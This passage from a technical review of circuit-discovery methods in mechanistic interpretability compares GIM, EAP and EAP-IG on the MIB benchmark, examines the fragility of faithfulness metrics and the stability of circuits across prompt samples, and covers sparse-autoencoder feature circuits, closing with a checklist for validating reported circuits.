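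GIM, by Edin and colleagues, keeps the route through the attention weights but halves the attention scores before calculating the softmax slope. In the earlier name-mover example, where the scores for "Mary" and "John" differ by 6, this changes the weights from 0.9975 and 0.0025 to 0.953 and 0.047. The slope is proportional to the product of the two weights, which becomes about 18 times as large.

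The halving rule prevents double counting. Suppose an input of 3 produces a query of 3 × 4 = 12 and a key of 3 × 5 = 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the full effect once through the query and once through the key. Halving the estimate corrects this. If a head affects only the query, the ordinary gradient estimate is already correct, and halving it makes it too small. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too coarse for single components.

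GIM changes only how the single backward pass works, so it should take little more compute than EAP. Its weakness on single heads was clearest on the indirect-object task in GPT-2, where Zhang and Wang measured an error of 54.7% for the five most important heads, against 18.1% for plain attribution patching. GIM may still be suitable for building circuits, because they depend on joint effects.

### The MIB benchmark

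*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares circuit methods on the indirect-object task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a hard part. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, but doesn't test every model on every task.

Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and plotting their faithfulness against size gives a curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. The table gives CMD when the replacement activations come from matched prompts.

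| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen, indirect object | Qwen, multiple choice | Llama, indirect object | Llama, ARC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
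| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

The version of EAP-IG that blends inputs did best on average over both measures. The version that blends activations needs more passes, because the number of passes also grows with the number of layers. Selecting whole components worked poorly, because including a component adds all its outgoing edges to the circuit.

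Exact patching did best on GPT-2 but badly on Qwen and on a model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit. On that model, exact patching ranked a randomly chosen circuit edge above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit only 28% of the time, compared with 73% for EAP. They suggest that exact patching did badly because it was so slow that they used fewer examples, and because it tests each edge separately.

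In later results from Edin and colleagues, GIM did better on CPR, averaging 2.13 compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG with blended inputs and 0.93 for EAP. On CMD, it was about equal to EAP-IG. A CPR of 2.13 means that the circuits had about twice the full model's normalised effect, averaged over all sizes. A method can achieve this by leaving out edges that work against the right answer. GIM's higher CPR therefore suggests that it separates helpful from harmful edges well, but not that its circuits match the model more closely.

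Both areas also depend mostly on large circuits, since circuits with 50–100% of the edges span half the range being measured and those with up to 10% span only a tenth. If a random circuit does nothing until it contains half the edges and then improves steadily, its CPR is 0.25 and its CMD 0.75, which are the values for random circuits in GPT-2. The low weight on small circuits can reconcile EAP's CMD of 0.03 with Hanna and colleagues' finding that its faithfulness levelled off at 0.6. Their circuits of 1,000 edges contained only about 3% of the model, so a shortfall of 0.4 up to that size would add 0.012 to the CMD. For finding a circuit small enough to study, the faithfulness curve at small sizes is more useful than either area.

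### What the test leaves out of the task

The score of a fixed circuit depends on more than the choice between mean and resample ablation. Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeats the test with small changes. Patching out edges instead of whole components raised the score, and the median was well over 100% when the test kept the circuit's token positions, the version closest to the published description of the circuit. Patching at every position lowered the score. The score also depended on the order of the names and the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations.

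Even the order of averaging affects the score, which is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Averaging before dividing gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. On the real task, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores was also widely spread.

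Which circuit is correct can depend on the ablation method. In a tiny transformer built to calculate what share of the tokens so far are "x", one edge carries only position information, which is the same for every prompt. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. Three search methods, including ACDC, had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit because Conmy and colleagues had defined it by zero ablation while the searches used resample ablation. With resample ablation for both, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

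### How much circuits change

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For EAP scores, it often exceeded the mean. A small change in the prompts can therefore move many edges across the cut-off.

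To see how much this alters circuits, they reran EAP-IG on changed data and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. They also counted how often a circuit's answer differed from the model's. The table shows averages over three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B), but the paraphrase averages exclude the subject–verb agreement task.

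| Change to the data | Average overlap | Answers that differ from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 44.0% |
| New datasets from the same generator | 0.790 | 30.0% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15.0% |

An overlap of 0.561 means that two 100-edge circuits share about 72 edges. Méloux and colleagues infer that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to the wording of the prompts. However, the rows are not directly comparable, because the paraphrase row omits a task on which the circuits' outputs often differed from the model's. New datasets also contain sampling noise, so their higher overlap may reflect some other difference, such as more distinct prompts.

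Changing the settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama, changing how the method averaged scores and replaced activations reduced the overlap with a reference circuit to 0.086 on the later-year task. Changing which gradients the method averaged reduced it to 0.071 on the indirect-object task. Judging by the circuit sizes, the two later-year circuits, with 10 and 28 edges, shared three edges, and the two indirect-object circuits, with 9 and 6, shared one. All the indirect-object circuits were tiny and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is little evidence about faithful circuits. The later-year result is more troubling because those two circuits disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts.

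The overlap measure gives every edge equal weight, so a circuit may have a stable core even when its other edges change. Edges can also change because the prompts require different mechanisms. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored all edges of Gemma-2-2B separately for 64 kinds of addition problem, defined by the number of digits in each operand. At a rank correlation of 0.6, the scores formed about five groups, including one for operands of equal length, one for a longer first operand and one for a longer second operand. At 0.4, all 64 kinds belonged to one group. A single "addition circuit" could therefore combine a shared core with edges that only some problems use.

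### Circuits of learned features

Heads and neurons often take part in many unrelated computations. Marks and colleagues instead built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

activation = constant + Σ (feature strength × feature direction) + error

The scores are computed as before, with feature strengths in place of activations. The error term, the part of the activation the dictionary does not reconstruct, is treated as a separate component.

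Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated this experiment on Pythia-70M, using Marks and colleagues' dictionaries and three types of subject–verb prompt. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Removing a few features from the full model also did as much damage as removing hundreds of neurons. RelP used a single backward pass to find circuits about as faithful as those that integrated gradients found with ten steps.

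The circuit is less simple than its small number of features suggests. Removing the error terms of the residual stream severely damaged performance, so the circuit depended on information that no feature described. Removing the error terms of the MLP and attention layers did less harm. Each feature also spans a whole activation vector, so a circuit of 100 features is not equivalent in size to one of 100 neurons.

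A compact circuit also doesn't necessarily have better units. In a second part of MIB, Mueller and colleagues looked for the part of an activation that represents a chosen variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. In Gemma-2-2B on ARC's easy questions, patching selected neurons produced the predicted result in 63% of cases on average across layers, compared with 54% for selected features. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions for the chosen variable, reached 76%.

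### Checks for a reported circuit

- **Exact test of the whole.** Run the finished circuit on prompts that played no part in finding it, with the same units and token positions as the claim. Repeat with a second ablation method and report both results.
- **Results for single prompts.** Compare the circuit's logit difference with the model's on each prompt, without dividing. A circuit that does much better than the model is also a poor match.
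- **Size.** Plot faithfulness at several sizes alongside random circuits of the same sizes, and test whether each group of edges is necessary.
- **Completeness.** Corrupt the circuit and see what the rest of the model can still do. Then remove the same groups of heads from the circuit and the full model, including suspected backups.
- **Stability.** Repeat the search on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts and list the edges that nearly always return. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap above 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.
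- **Settings and subtasks.** Repeat the search with another scoring method, and separately for each kind of prompt that might need its own mechanism.
- **Error terms.** For a circuit of learned features, report faithfulness with and without them.
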